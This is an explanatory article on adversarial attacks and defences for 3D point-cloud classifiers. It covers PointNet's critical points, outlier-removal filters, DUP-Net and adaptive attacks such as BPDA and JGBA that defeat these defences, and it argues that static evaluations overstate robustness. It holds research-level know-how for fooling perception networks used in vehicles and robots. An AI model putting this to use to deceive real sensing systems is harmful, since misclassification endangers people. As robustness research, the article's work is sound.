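# Attacks and defences on 3D point-cloud networks: why each defence is followed by an attack that defeats it

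## Point clouds, the networks that classify them, and adaptive attacks

A point cloud is an unordered set of 3D coordinates sampled from the surfaces of an object or scene. Point clouds come from depth cameras and from LiDAR units, which measure distance with laser pulses. Self-driving cars, drones and robots use neural networks to identify what the points belong to. An attacker can make such a network label a bottle as a sofa by moving, adding or removing some of the points, often too subtly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

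The first attacks built for point clouds appeared in 2018, and defences soon followed. A new defence typically does well against the attacks already published. Then someone designs an attack against that specific defence, and the defended network's accuracy falls, sometimes to zero. This happens partly because of how the networks work and partly because of how researchers choose the attacks they test against.

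### PointNet and its critical points

Image networks rely on a fixed grid of pixels, but a point cloud has no grid or order. A file can list the same 1,024 points in any sequence, and the network should give the same answer every time. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) met this requirement with a simple design that many later networks build on.

PointNet applies one small network, $h$, to every point separately, turning its three coordinates into a list of $K$ numbers called features ($K$ is typically 1,024). Max pooling then keeps, for each feature, only the largest value that any point produced. A final set of layers, $\gamma$, turns those $K$ maxima into a score for each class:

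$$F(X) = \gamma\Big(\max_{x \in X} h(x)\Big)$$

The maximum of a set does not depend on the order of its members, so the order of the points does not affect the output. Qi and colleagues compared max pooling, which gave 87.1% accuracy, with averaging the features (83.8%) and sorting the points before feeding them to an ordinary network (45.0%). Two extra components that align the input raised PointNet's accuracy to 89.2%.

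Those figures come from ModelNet40, which contains 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 classes, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Qi and colleagues sampled 1,024 points from the surface of each object and scaled them to fit a sphere of radius 1. Most work on attacks and defences has kept roughly this set-up, so "accuracy" usually means accuracy on clean, complete, isolated shapes, which are quite different from the data a scanner on a moving car collects.

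Max pooling keeps only the largest value of each feature, so deleting a point can change the output only if that point supplies a maximum. The points that supply at least one maximum form the critical set, which has at most $K$ members. Qi and colleagues proved that this set determines the output. Any cloud that contains it gets exactly the same scores, provided none of the cloud's other points has a feature value above the existing maximum for that feature. When plotted, the critical points roughly trace the object's skeleton.

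This helps against accidental damage. With half the points missing at random, PointNet's accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points. But an attacker can use the gradient of the network's error to choose which points to change. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* that max pooling sends the gradient of each feature back to a single point. In one example from *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020), PointNet misclassifies a cloud of 1,024 points after 15 of them are changed.

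Two successors to PointNet appear in nearly every experiment. PointNet++, by Qi, Yi and colleagues (2017), applies PointNet repeatedly to small neighbourhoods nested inside larger ones, so that it also learns local shape. DGCNN, from *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (2018), computes features on the links between neighbouring points and recomputes which points are neighbours after each layer. Newer networks are also vulnerable. In *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025), adversarial clouds computed on DGCNN also fooled four other networks, including Point Transformer and Mamba3D.

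### Shifting, adding and dropping points

An attacker can shift existing points, add new ones or drop some. Papers still sort attacks this way, including the defence paper *APC* (2026).

*Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018), the first extensive attack study, covered shifting and adding points. Xiang and colleagues took 25 test objects from each of ten ModelNet40 classes and tried to make PointNet assign each object to each of the other nine classes, for a total of 2,250 attempts. Shifting points succeeded every time. The average total displacement was about 0.30. If spread evenly over 1,024 points, this would move each point by less than 1% of the object's radius. Adding scattered points also succeeded every time. They started each new point on top of a critical point, moved it with an optimiser, and discarded the points that barely moved.

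They also tried a harder version in which the attacker may add only one to three compact clusters. They started the clusters where objects of the *target* class have their critical points. One cluster worked in 78.8% of attempts and three worked in 99.3%. Three miniature aeroplanes floating near the object worked in 97.3%. They said it was an open question how anyone would place such points in front of a real scanner.

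Xiang and colleagues ruled out removing points, to guarantee that the cloud would still cover the object's surface. In *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) attacked networks by removing points. A point is either present or absent, so deletion has no gradient to follow. They instead approximated deletion by moving the point to the centre of the cloud, which is a continuous change with almost the same effect. PointNet gave the same answer in more than 95% of the pairs they compared. This let them score each point by how fast the network's error grows as the point moves inward, delete the few with the highest scores, recompute the scores, and repeat.

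Deleting 200 of 1,024 points at random left PointNet with 87.7% accuracy on ModelNet40, while deleting the 200 that this procedure selected left it with 44.3%. The same procedure reduced PointNet++ to 58.5% and DGCNN to 64.2%. The best strategy based only on the critical set, deleting the points that supply the most maxima, reduced PointNet's accuracy to 58.1%. The critical set therefore identifies the points that determine the output but is a poor guide to how much each one matters.

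The deleted points tend to form clusters, such as the base of a lamp, and Zheng and colleagues note that people also mistake some of the remaining shapes for other objects. Part of the lost accuracy therefore comes from missing information, which no defence could be expected to recover.

### Searching for an attack

Before searching, an attacker needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. The attacker can see the model's parameters and gradients in a white-box setting but not in a black-box setting. Much of the work on point clouds uses two search methods that were first developed for images.

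Projected gradient descent, or PGD, fixes a budget and looks for the worst input within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the allowed changes as a set $S$, for instance all changes that move no coordinate by more than $\epsilon$. Each step is

$$X_{k+1} = \Pi_{S}\big(X_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_X L(X_k, y)\big)$$

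Here $L$ is the model's loss on the correct label $y$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $\Pi_S$ projects the result back into the budget whenever a step exceeds it. Some versions normalise the gradient in another way instead of taking its sign.

The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change that works:

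$$\min_{X'} \; D(X, X') + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(X')_i - Z(X')_t,\; 0\Big)$$

$D$ is a distance and $Z(X')_i$ is the raw score for class $i$. The second term is a penalty that reaches zero once the target class $t$ scores at least as high as every other class. A binary search finds a constant $c$ just large enough for the attack to succeed. Xiang and colleagues applied this method to point clouds.

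PGD gives robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs still classified correctly, at a stated budget, while Carlini-Wagner gives a success rate and the size of the change. The success rate means little without that size.

### Four ways to measure the change

For shifted points the usual measures are $L_2$, the square root of the sum of all squared displacements, and $L_\infty$, the largest change to any single coordinate. Both compare point 1 with point 1, point 2 with point 2 and so on. They therefore need clouds of equal size, as Naderi and Bajić (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, explain in their survey. Once the attacker adds or drops points, researchers turn to measures that match each point with its nearest neighbour in the other cloud. In the form that Xiang and colleagues used, these are

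$$D_{\text{Hausdorff}} = \max_{y \in X'} \min_{x \in X} \|x-y\|^2, \qquad D_{\text{Chamfer}} = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{y \in X'} \min_{x \in X} \|x-y\|^2$$

Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from a point in one cloud to its nearest point in the other, while Chamfer distance averages these nearest-point distances. The four measures can differ even for a cloud of two points. Let the original cloud be $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,0,0)$.

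| Change | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ | Hausdorff | Chamfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one point sideways by 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| Move both points sideways by 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Swap the two points | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Put the second point on top of the first | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The first change is smaller than the second under $L_2$ and Chamfer, but larger under $L_\infty$ and Hausdorff. Swapping the points leaves the set unchanged, yet its $L_2$ distance is the highest value in the table. In the last row, half the object is missing, but both nearest-neighbour measures are still zero because they are computed only from the altered cloud to the original. Computing them in the other direction as well would detect the loss.

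Papers differ on whether to do that, whether to square the distances and whether to average them, so results from two papers are often not comparable. Naderi and Bajić sum the Chamfer distance over both directions. Their Hausdorff formula runs in the opposite direction to the one above, although their verbal description matches the one above.

The choice of distance measure also shapes the attack. When Xiang and colleagues added points to a cloud, a Hausdorff penalty led to more new points than a Chamfer penalty. The Chamfer penalty produced more obvious outliers because it averages distances, so one distant point has little effect when many others are close. *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) reports a similar effect when existing points are moved. Limiting the total $L_2$ change to the whole cloud allowed the points with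 the largest gradients to move far and become outliers, which did not happen when every point moved the same distance. The two attacks succeeded about equally often against undefended PointNet (90.1% and 88.1% of the time, respectively), but a defence that looks for stray points could fare very differently against them.

### Static and adaptive attacks

Many defences clean the point cloud $X$ before the classifier receives it. If $g$ is the cleaning step and $f$ is the classifier, the defended system computes $f(g(X))$. To judge a test of this system, we need to know which function the attacker differentiated.

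In a static attack, the attacker finds an $X'$ that fools the bare classifier $f$, and the evaluator then feeds $X'$ to the defended classifier $f(g(\cdot))$, where $g$ cleans the input. A good score shows that $g$ undoes changes computed without regard to $g$. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and differentiates $f(g(X))$ to look for an input that still fools $f$ after cleaning. This distinction is separate from the one between white-box and black-box access. A paper can truthfully report a white-box attack if the attacker had every parameter of $f$, even if the search ignored $g$.

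Differentiating the whole system is difficult when $g$ deletes points or rounds coordinates, because the chain rule requires the derivative of $g$ and these operations have no useful one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard remedy, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real $g$ on the forward pass and replaces it on the backward pass with a differentiable function that behaves similarly. For a cleaning step, this function can often be the identity, which returns its input unchanged, because a good cleaner alters most inputs only slightly. If $g$ is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. A defence that only hides or distorts gradients, which researchers call gradient masking, therefore provides little protection.

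A static score can overstate a network's true robust accuracy, which is its accuracy under the worst allowed inputs. Any particular attack may miss some of those inputs, so the accuracy measured under it is equal to or higher than the true figure. An attack that ignores half of the system may overstate robust accuracy by a large amount.

New attacks were already defeating defences for image classifiers before anyone attacked a point-cloud network. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks that succeeded against it 100% of the time. Testing a defence against adaptive attacks doesn't guarantee that it is robust. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, none of them for point clouds. Nearly all the papers included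 some adaptive evaluation, but stronger attacks using only well-known techniques circumvented all thirteen defences.

The warning has been in print for years, and the tools to act on it are ordinary. Yet *Beyond Defenses* (2026), a review of the field, describes statistical outlier removal, a filter that deletes points unusually far from their nearest neighbours, as "very simple yet effective". Why do defences that score well against static attacks keep failing against adaptive ones, and why do people keep trusting those scores until the defences fail?

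## Outlier removal and attacks that keep points close together

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) predates the attacks it is meant to stop. Roboticists proposed it in 2008 to remove stray points from scanner data. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018) put it in front of a classifier as a defence in *DUP-Net*, which follows the filter with a network that adds points. They also tested the filter alone. SOR needs no training and works with any classifier, which helps to explain why it is still in use.

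### How the filter works

SOR rests on the assumption that points sampled from a surface are spaced fairly evenly, so a point that is unusually far from its neighbours probably doesn't belong there. For each point $x_i$, the filter finds the $k$ nearest other points and averages the distances to them:

$$d_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x_j \in \mathrm{kNN}(x_i)} \|x_i - x_j\|$$

It then computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the $d_i$ in the cloud, and keeps only the points with

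$$d_i < \mu + \alpha\sigma$$

Zhou and colleagues chose $k=2$ and $\alpha=1.1$, and both *APC* and *Beyond Defenses* still used those values in 2026. These values make the filter fairly strict. If the distances in a clean cloud followed a bell curve, it would remove about 14% of the points. Even so, PointNet's accuracy on clean clouds fell only from 88.3% to 86.5% with the filter in place.

### The first tests

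Early attacks penalised total displacement, which let the optimiser move a few points a long way and left outliers that SOR could remove. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 300 attacked clouds, labelling the 4% of points that had moved furthest as adversarial. In most clouds, adversarial points made up a larger share of the points SOR deleted than of the points deleted at random.

Deleting points at random, usually called simple random sampling, is itself a defence. Zhou and colleagues deleted 500 of the 1,024 points. PointNet still classifies well after random losses, but an attack that depends on a few displaced points loses about half of them. Zhou and colleagues reported the following accuracy figures for PointNet.

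| Input | No defence | Random sampling | SOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.3% | 83.0% | 86.5% |
| Shifted points ($L_2$ penalty) | 0.7% | 64.7% | 81.4% |
| Added points (Hausdorff penalty) | 12.7% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| Added points (Chamfer penalty) | 11.8% | 59.5% | 59.1% |
| 200 points dropped | 39.1% | 35.1% | 36.8% |

SOR earned its reputation against shifted points, but against added points it did no better than deleting points at random. This is probably because the attack starts each new point on top of a critical point and penalises it for leaving the surface, so many of the new points have close neighbours. Against dropped points, both defences made matters slightly worse because they removed still more of the object.

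These attacks were static. Zhou and colleagues state that the attackers did not know about the filter, and they argue that it is hard to bypass because it has no usable derivative. To support this, they trained a version of PointNet that randomly drops half the points' features just before max pooling, a step an attacker can differentiate through. Its accuracy against shifted and added points was 0%. They concluded that a differentiable layer cannot replace a non-differentiable one. A less favourable reading is that deleting points protects the classifier only while the attacker cannot differentiate through the deletion.

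Liu and colleagues tested a similar filter on 16 easily distinguished classes from ModelNet40, using ten neighbours and a threshold one standard deviation above the mean. Their most effective attack on PointNet produced an error rate of 74.2%, which the filter cut to 16.2%. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples, reduced it only to 37.1%. The filter even helped against the version of the attack that moves every point the same distance and so creates no outliers, cutting the error rate from 64.5% to 19.7%.

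They concluded that point clouds are "inherently more robust" than images, for three reasons. Clean points follow a predictable distribution that a defender can restore. Max pooling gives the attacker no gradient for the non-critical points, and the network uses these points once the altered ones are deleted. A defender can also delete points without disturbing the overall shape.

The argument about hidden points holds only against static attacks, because an adaptive attacker gets the gradient of whichever points affect the output after filtering. The other two reasons describe the data and are stronger, but they also help attackers. An attacker who keeps the usual spacing between points can evade the filter, and deleting points is itself a form of attack.

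Another observation by Liu and colleagues has held up better. Unlike pixel values, which have a limited range, points can be moved anywhere, so without some outlier removal an attack could succeed by making absurd changes. On this view, SOR is a minimum test that any attack should have to pass, which is a much weaker claim than calling it a defence.

Random sampling can also help detect adversarial clouds. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, made many copies of each cloud, altering them by sampling, adding noise or rounding coordinates. They classified the copies and measured how much the scores varied, expecting more variation for adversarial clouds. At a cutoff that wrongly rejected 5% of clean clouds, the best settings caught 93% of clouds with 32 added points and 61% of clouds with shifted points.

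They then attacked their own detector by averaging the gradient over 100 altered copies at each step. In most cases, the detector caught this attack more easily than the plain one. This is weak evidence for the detector because the attack was poor. Even without the detector, PointNet kept 87.8% accuracy against the version aimed at random sampling, compared with 9.3% against the plain attack at the same budget. The attack's objective also left out the variance that the detector measures.

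### What the threshold lets through

A small calculation shows how much room SOR leaves. The numbers are illustrative, on a scale where the object has radius 1. Suppose that $\mu = 0.030$ and $\sigma = 0.005$, so that with $\alpha = 1.1$ the threshold is

$$0.030 + 1.1 \times 0.005 = 0.0355$$

If a point on a flat part of the surface has its two nearest neighbours both 0.030 away, lifting it straight up by a height $h$ increases its average distance to them to $\sqrt{0.030^2 + h^2}$. This stays below the threshold as long as $h$ is less than about 0.019, so an attacker can move a single point by nearly 2% of the object's radius without the defence removing it.

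Moving points together is far more effective because it preserves the distances between them. If a patch of 50 points rises by 0.1 as a block, only points near its edge can lose a close neighbour. With $k=2$, even three points are enough. If they stay 0.030 apart, each has $d_i = 0.030$, and the filter keeps them wherever they end up.

The attacker can also move the threshold, because the filter computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the attacked cloud. Suppose that 3% of the points, about 31 of 1,024, sit far out at $d_i = 0.2$ while the rest keep their original distances. Then

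$$\mu' = 0.97 \times 0.030 + 0.03 \times 0.2 = 0.0351$$

$$\sigma' = \sqrt{0.97 \times 0.005^2 + 0.97 \times 0.03 \times (0.2-0.030)^2} \approx 0.0294$$

and the threshold rises to about 0.067. SOR still deletes the 31 decoys, but an isolated point can now rise by 0.060 and survive, three times as far as before. *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (2021) reports the same effect from the other side. SOR is harder to evade when the attacker adds only a few points, because the mean then hardly moves. That attack gets past the filter anyway by keeping its new points very close to the surface.

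### The kNN attack

Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, built an attack on the idea of keeping neighbours close. They wanted adversarial objects that a 3D printer could make, and stray points spoil a printable surface just as they give an attack away to SOR. Their attack, now usually known as the kNN attack, takes the Carlini-Wagner objective with a Chamfer penalty and adds the term

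$$D_{\text{kNN}}(X') = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_i w_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the average squared distance from point $i$ to its nearest neighbours. The weight $w_i$ is 1 if $d_i$ exceeds 1.1 standard deviations of all the $d_i$, and 0 otherwise. This is close to the filter's rule, rewritten as a penalty that an optimiser can reduce. The attack does not need to differentiate SOR, because it pulls points back towards their neighbours before the filter runs. It also caps each point's movement at 0.1 and optimises on a different random subset of points at each step, so that it does not depend on particular points surviving.

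The experiments tested the attack on PointNet++ with 20 objects from each of six classes. After each attack, a surface was rebuilt from the altered points, and new points were sampled from it, choosing those closest to the altered cloud. Statistical outlier removal (SOR) was then applied with 30 combinations of its parameters $k$ and $\alpha$. The attack succeeded 98.4% to 99.9% of the time when any wrong label counted as success. The range was 82.5% to 96.0% when the attacker had to produce the class that the network ranked second, and 43.1% to 68.5% when the target class was chosen at random.

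At $k=2$ and $\alpha=1.0$, close to the usual setting, SOR slightly raised the three success rates, from 95.3%, 92.1% and 60.8% to 99.0%, 95.5% and 67.4%. Tsai and colleagues also ran Zhang and colleagues' noise-based detector, which they had not considered when designing the attack. With the cutoff set at 5% false alarms, the detector missed at least 75% of the successful attacks that aimed at any wrong label, at every noise level.

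Sampling points at random from the rebuilt surface, rather than choosing the closest ones, cut the rate at which the attack produced any wrong label from 95.3% to an average of about 50%. Some of the attack's success therefore came from an uneven spread of points, which fresh sampling removes. Seven of ten objects still fooled the network after being printed and scanned again. On scans of those seven, the attack succeeded 80.5% of the time against a version of SOR that deletes every point with an above-average $d_i$.

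### Attacking the filter directly

In *Efficient Joint Gradient Based Attack Against SOR Defense for 3D Point Cloud*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2020) included the SOR filter in the gradient calculation. Naderi and Bajić describe this joint gradient based attack (JGBA) as an extension of PGD built to defeat SOR. In *Robust Structured Declarative Classifiers for 3D Point Clouds*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe JGBA as a case of BPDA because it replaces SOR with a linear approximation.

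It is easy to see why a linear approximation is available. For any particular cloud, SOR just selects some rows from the list of coordinates. We can write this as

$$g(X) = M(X)\,X$$

where each row of $M$ contains a single 1, marking a point that survives. $M$ jumps whenever a point crosses the threshold, so the exact derivative is of little use. But if the attacker holds $M$ fixed for one step, $g$ is linear and the chain rule gives

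$$\nabla_X L = M^{\top}\, \nabla_{g(X)} L$$

The surviving points receive the classifier's gradient and the deleted points receive zero. The attacker takes a small step, runs the real filter again to get a new $M$, and repeats. This is the simplest approximation of its kind, and it takes little more computation than an ordinary PGD step. The filter's lack of a derivative, which Zhou and colleagues had presented as a source of security, therefore hinders the attacker only slightly.

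The released code, *JGBA-pointcloud-attack* (2020), covers PointNet, two versions of PointNet++ and DGCNN. Its example commands use 40 steps of size 0.01 within a budget of 0.1. The code page describes the success rates only as "satisfying". Separately, Li and colleagues report that DUP-Net, with PointNet as the classifier, was about 70 percentage points less accurate under JGBA than their own classifier, which scored 89.5%. DUP-Net's accuracy was therefore roughly 20%. In 2018, it had scored 84.5% against the static shifting attack.

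The 89.5% needs the same scrutiny. Li and colleagues propose a classifier that projects each point onto a lattice and turns the result into an image. They attribute its robustness partly to the inaccurate gradients that attackers obtain from the projection. This is another form of gradient masking, and an attacker with a better substitute for the projection might defeat this classifier as JGBA defeated SOR.

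### SOR's record in 2026

SOR still appears in new comparisons, and its scores still depend heavily on the attack. The comparison in *APC* (published in April 2026) includes HiT-ADV, an attack that hides its changes in geometrically complex areas. The figures below are PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40, which is 87.6% on clean clouds.

| Attack | No defence | Random sampling | SOR |
|---|---|---|---|
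| Plain shifting | 0.0% | 79.7% | 85.4% |
| Adding 100 points | 0.0% | 81.5% | 80.9% |
| Adding three clusters | 0.2% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| kNN attack | 4.7% | 29.7% | 65.3% |
| HiT-ADV | 0.9% | 17.7% | 16.7% |
| Dropping 200 points | 36.1% | 34.6% | 38.6% |
| Average of all 11 attacks | 6.0% | 55.7% | 65.8% |

SOR nearly restores clean accuracy against plain shifting, the kind of attack it first became known for stopping, but does slightly worse than random deletion against HiT-ADV. Its 65.8% average depends mostly on which eleven attacks were tested, and these did not include JGBA, which was designed specifically to defeat SOR.

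The clusters in this comparison may have been too loose to evade the filter, which would explain the score against them. Three points can evade a filter with $k=2$ if they are close together, but this attack used a Chamfer penalty, which keeps new points near the object and doesn't keep them near each other.

With PointNet++ and SOR, *APC* reports 50.4% accuracy against the kNN attack, whereas Tsai and colleagues had fooled the network on almost every object, possibly because they kept optimising until the wrong class led by 15 in raw score. That makes an attack harder to undo than one that stops as soon as the label changes. They also used only six classes and started from objects that the network classified correctly. Scores against the kNN attack are hard to interpret unless such settings are reported.

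*Beyond Defenses* offers a cleaner comparison because it uses the same filter and the same ordinarily trained network throughout. With SOR, accuracy was 53.4% under PGD with an $L_2$ budget and 14.8% under PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget, and it averaged 33.8% across eight attacks. Under an $L_\infty$ budget no point can move far, so few become outliers. The two budgets may not allow equally strong attacks, which could account for part of the gap, but the threshold calculation also predicts lower accuracy under the $L_\infty$ budget.

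### Choosing points by their effect on the classifier

SOR takes no account of what the classifier does with a point. Li, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *PointCVaR*, use the classifier itself to decide which points to delete. They give each point a risk, which measures how strongly a small change to that point's features would change a score $S$:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} \frac{\big\|\partial S/\partial x_i^{(l)}\big\|}{\big\|\nabla_{\mathcal{F}^{(l)}} S\big\|}$$

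The sum runs over the $L$ layers in which each point still has its own feature vector $x_i^{(l)}$, and $\mathcal{F}^{(l)}$ is the set of those vectors. The score combines the classifier's loss with $\sigma$, the same measure of uneven point spacing that SOR uses.

In most clouds a few points have much higher risk than the rest, and added noise or adversarial points make the tail of the risk distribution heavier. The method looks for the deletions that most reduce conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the losses in the worst few per cent of cases. If removing a few points hardly changes the risks of the others, this amounts to deleting the points with the highest risk. One version deletes 8% of the points in a single pass, and another deletes 5% over 20 rounds, recomputing the risks each time.

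PointCVaR's advantage over SOR is small where SOR already does well and large where the unwanted points sit close together. With PointNet on ModelNet40, accuracy against points added under a Chamfer penalty was 84.9% with SOR and 88.7% with single-pass PointCVaR. When the attack placed whole miniature objects near the target, accuracy was 36.9% with SOR and 62.8% with 20-round PointCVaR.

The difference was largest against a backdoor attack, in which someone corrupts the training data so that the network gives a chosen label whenever a small sphere of points appears. With SOR, accuracy was 4.1%, the same as with no defence. The 20-round version raised it to 85.7%, while five rounds gave only 35.8%. Replacing SOR with the single-pass version inside DUP-Net raised accuracy from 77.1% to 81.8% against the kNN attack, and from 40.1% to 81.7% against an attack that moves points along the surface.

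PointCVaR removes high-risk points, but these are often informative, much like the points that Zheng and colleagues' attack deletes. The 20-round version lowers accuracy on clean clouds to 85%.

The main experiments show PointCVaR's lead over SOR only on attacks that were not designed to defeat PointCVaR; they don't test attacks that target it. Such an attack could hold the selection of points to delete fixed for one step, as with SOR, and recompute it before the next. Against the 20-round version, each step would take more computation, and this approximation might work less well than it does for SOR. An attacker could also exploit the fact that PointCVaR deletes a set share of the cloud, about 51 or 82 points out of 1,024. Filling that quota with high-risk decoy points of no importance could leave the harmful ones in place.

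## DUP-Net and GvG-PointNet++, two defences broken by one study

An outlier filter leaves gaps where it deletes points, and these gaps can also confuse a classifier. DUP-Net, by Zhou and colleagues, removes outliers with SOR and then fills the gaps with a second network. GvG-PointNet++, from a team that included three of the same researchers, discards suspicious features inside the classifier and does not change the input. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification*, Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) attacked both defences with full knowledge of how they worked, and accuracy fell to zero or close to it.

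### Filtering the cloud and refilling it

DUP-Net runs SOR and then passes the remaining points to PU-Net, an existing network that makes sparse clouds denser. PU-Net's training loss favours points that lie on the object's surface and penalises points that bunch together. Zhou and colleagues justified the upsampling with the manifold assumption, which holds that realistic point clouds occupy a small, smooth region of the space of all possible clouds. An attack moves a cloud out of that region, and a network that has learned only to produce realistic surfaces should move it back.

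DUP-Net computes $f(p(g(X)))$, where $g$ is the filter (SOR), $p$ the upsampler (PU-Net) and $f$ the classifier. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on static attacks, the filter and the upsampler helped against different attacks. On shifted points, PU-Net alone raised PointNet's accuracy from 0.7% to only 23.9%, while SOR alone raised it to 81.4% and the full pipeline to 84.5%. When the attacker had dropped 200 points, PU-Net alone raised accuracy from 39.1% to 48.1%, but with SOR applied first it reached only 43.7%. Against three added miniature objects, DUP-Net scored 68.4%, well below the 92.4% achieved by deleting 500 points at random.

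Zhou and colleagues also computed attacks on PointNet and tested the resulting point clouds on other networks. DGCNN classified 91.2% of the shifted clouds correctly with no defence, but only 40.7% with DUP-Net in front. They concluded that DUP-Net suits only white-box attacks, and that a defender facing black-box attacks doesn't need it. But their white-box attacker knew everything about PointNet and nothing about DUP-Net. The experiments therefore support the defence only against attackers who know the classifier but not the defence, and a defender has little reason to expect that.

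### How attackers get round a missing gradient

Zhou and colleagues expected the filter to stop better-informed attackers too, because it has no useful derivative. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) had already examined that argument for images. It uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable. Some defences contain a step with no useful derivative. Others use randomness, which makes the gradient from any single run unreliable, or a long chain of computations that makes the gradient vanish or explode. In all these cases, inputs that the model misclassifies may still exist but are harder to find by following the gradient.

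Their remedy for broken derivatives was BPDA, with its differentiable stand-in on the backward pass. When the stand-in is the identity function, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The right-hand side is the classifier's ordinary gradient, evaluated at the *cleaned* input. The attacker uses it to update the uncleaned input, runs the real cleaner again, and repeats.

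A made-up example with one coordinate shows why this works. Suppose a defence rounds the coordinate to the nearest 0.1, the clean value is 0.32, and the bare classifier changes its answer above 0.33. A static attack stops at 0.34, which the defence rounds to 0.3, restoring the correct label. An attacker who differentiates the rounding exactly gets a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the coordinate never moves. With BPDA, the attacker instead takes the classifier's gradient at the rounded value, 0.3, which points upward, and raises the raw coordinate in steps of 0.02. At 0.34 the coordinate still rounds to 0.3, but at 0.36 it rounds to 0.4 and the attack succeeds. The rounding has only doubled the necessary change, from 0.02 to 0.04.

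The real filter has to stay in the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. Zhou and colleagues had tried a differentiable layer meant to simulate the filter, but Carlini-Wagner attacks that shifted or added points defeated it, and they concluded that no such layer could simulate the filter. BPDA doesn't need it to, because the stand-in only has to supply a rough direction and the attack is still tested against the real filter.

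The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the search often takes more steps. Athalye and colleagues reject extra computation as a form of security. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially, while staying within the perturbation limits set in the original papers. One of the six closely resembles DUP-Net, since it dropped pixels at random and rebuilt the image from the rest. The best defences in its family of input transformations had kept over 60% accuracy, but averaging over the randomness and using BPDA for the reconstruction reduced accuracy to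 0%. Another defence, PixelDefend, used a generative model to move each image back towards natural images. Its designers had dismissed an attack on the complete system because differentiating through it was too hard and took too much computation. BPDA avoided that differentiation and reduced accuracy from the reported 46% to 9%.

### Attacking the whole of DUP-Net

For DUP-Net, the attacker can't simply substitute the identity, because the filter shortens the list of points and PU-Net lengthens it again. Sun and colleagues dealt with the two components separately. PU-Net is an ordinary differentiable network, so $f(p(\cdot))$ is just a longer classifier, and gradients pass through it without any tricks. SOR needs an approximation, and theirs is the one that makes JGBA work, with the filter's selection of points held fixed for each step. If the mask $m_i$ is 1 for a surviving point and 0 for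 a deleted one, then

$$\nabla_{x_i} L\big(f(p(g(X)))\big) \approx m_i \, \nabla_{x_i} L\big(f(p(X'))\big), \qquad X' = g(X)$$

The stand-in is again the identity on the surviving points. It doesn't account for how moving one point can change which others survive, but the attacker recomputes the mask after every step, so the error doesn't build up.

Sun and colleagues ran this on DUP-Net's released code, with PointNet as the classifier and the usual filter settings. They used a Carlini-Wagner attack with an $L_2$ penalty on 250 objects, 25 from each of ten ModelNet40 classes, and aimed each at a chosen wrong label. They set the penalty's weight with a ten-step binary search, running up to 500 iterations at each step. They also ran PGD for 200 steps with an $L_\infty$ budget $\epsilon$, counting any wrong label as a success. The columns give accuracy for the classifier alone, with only the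 upsampler, and with the full defence, followed by the mean $L_2$ change.

| Attack | PointNet | With PU-Net | DUP-Net | Mean $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 87.5% | 86.3% | 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner on $f$ | 0.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| Carlini-Wagner on $f(p(\cdot))$ | 2.3% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| Carlini-Wagner on $f(p(g(\cdot)))$ | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.62 |
| PGD, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 7.1% | 5.9% | 5.4% | – |
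| PGD, $\epsilon = 0.025$ | 3.5% | 2.8% | 2.1% | – |
| PGD, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.8% | – |
| PGD, $\epsilon = 0.075$ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

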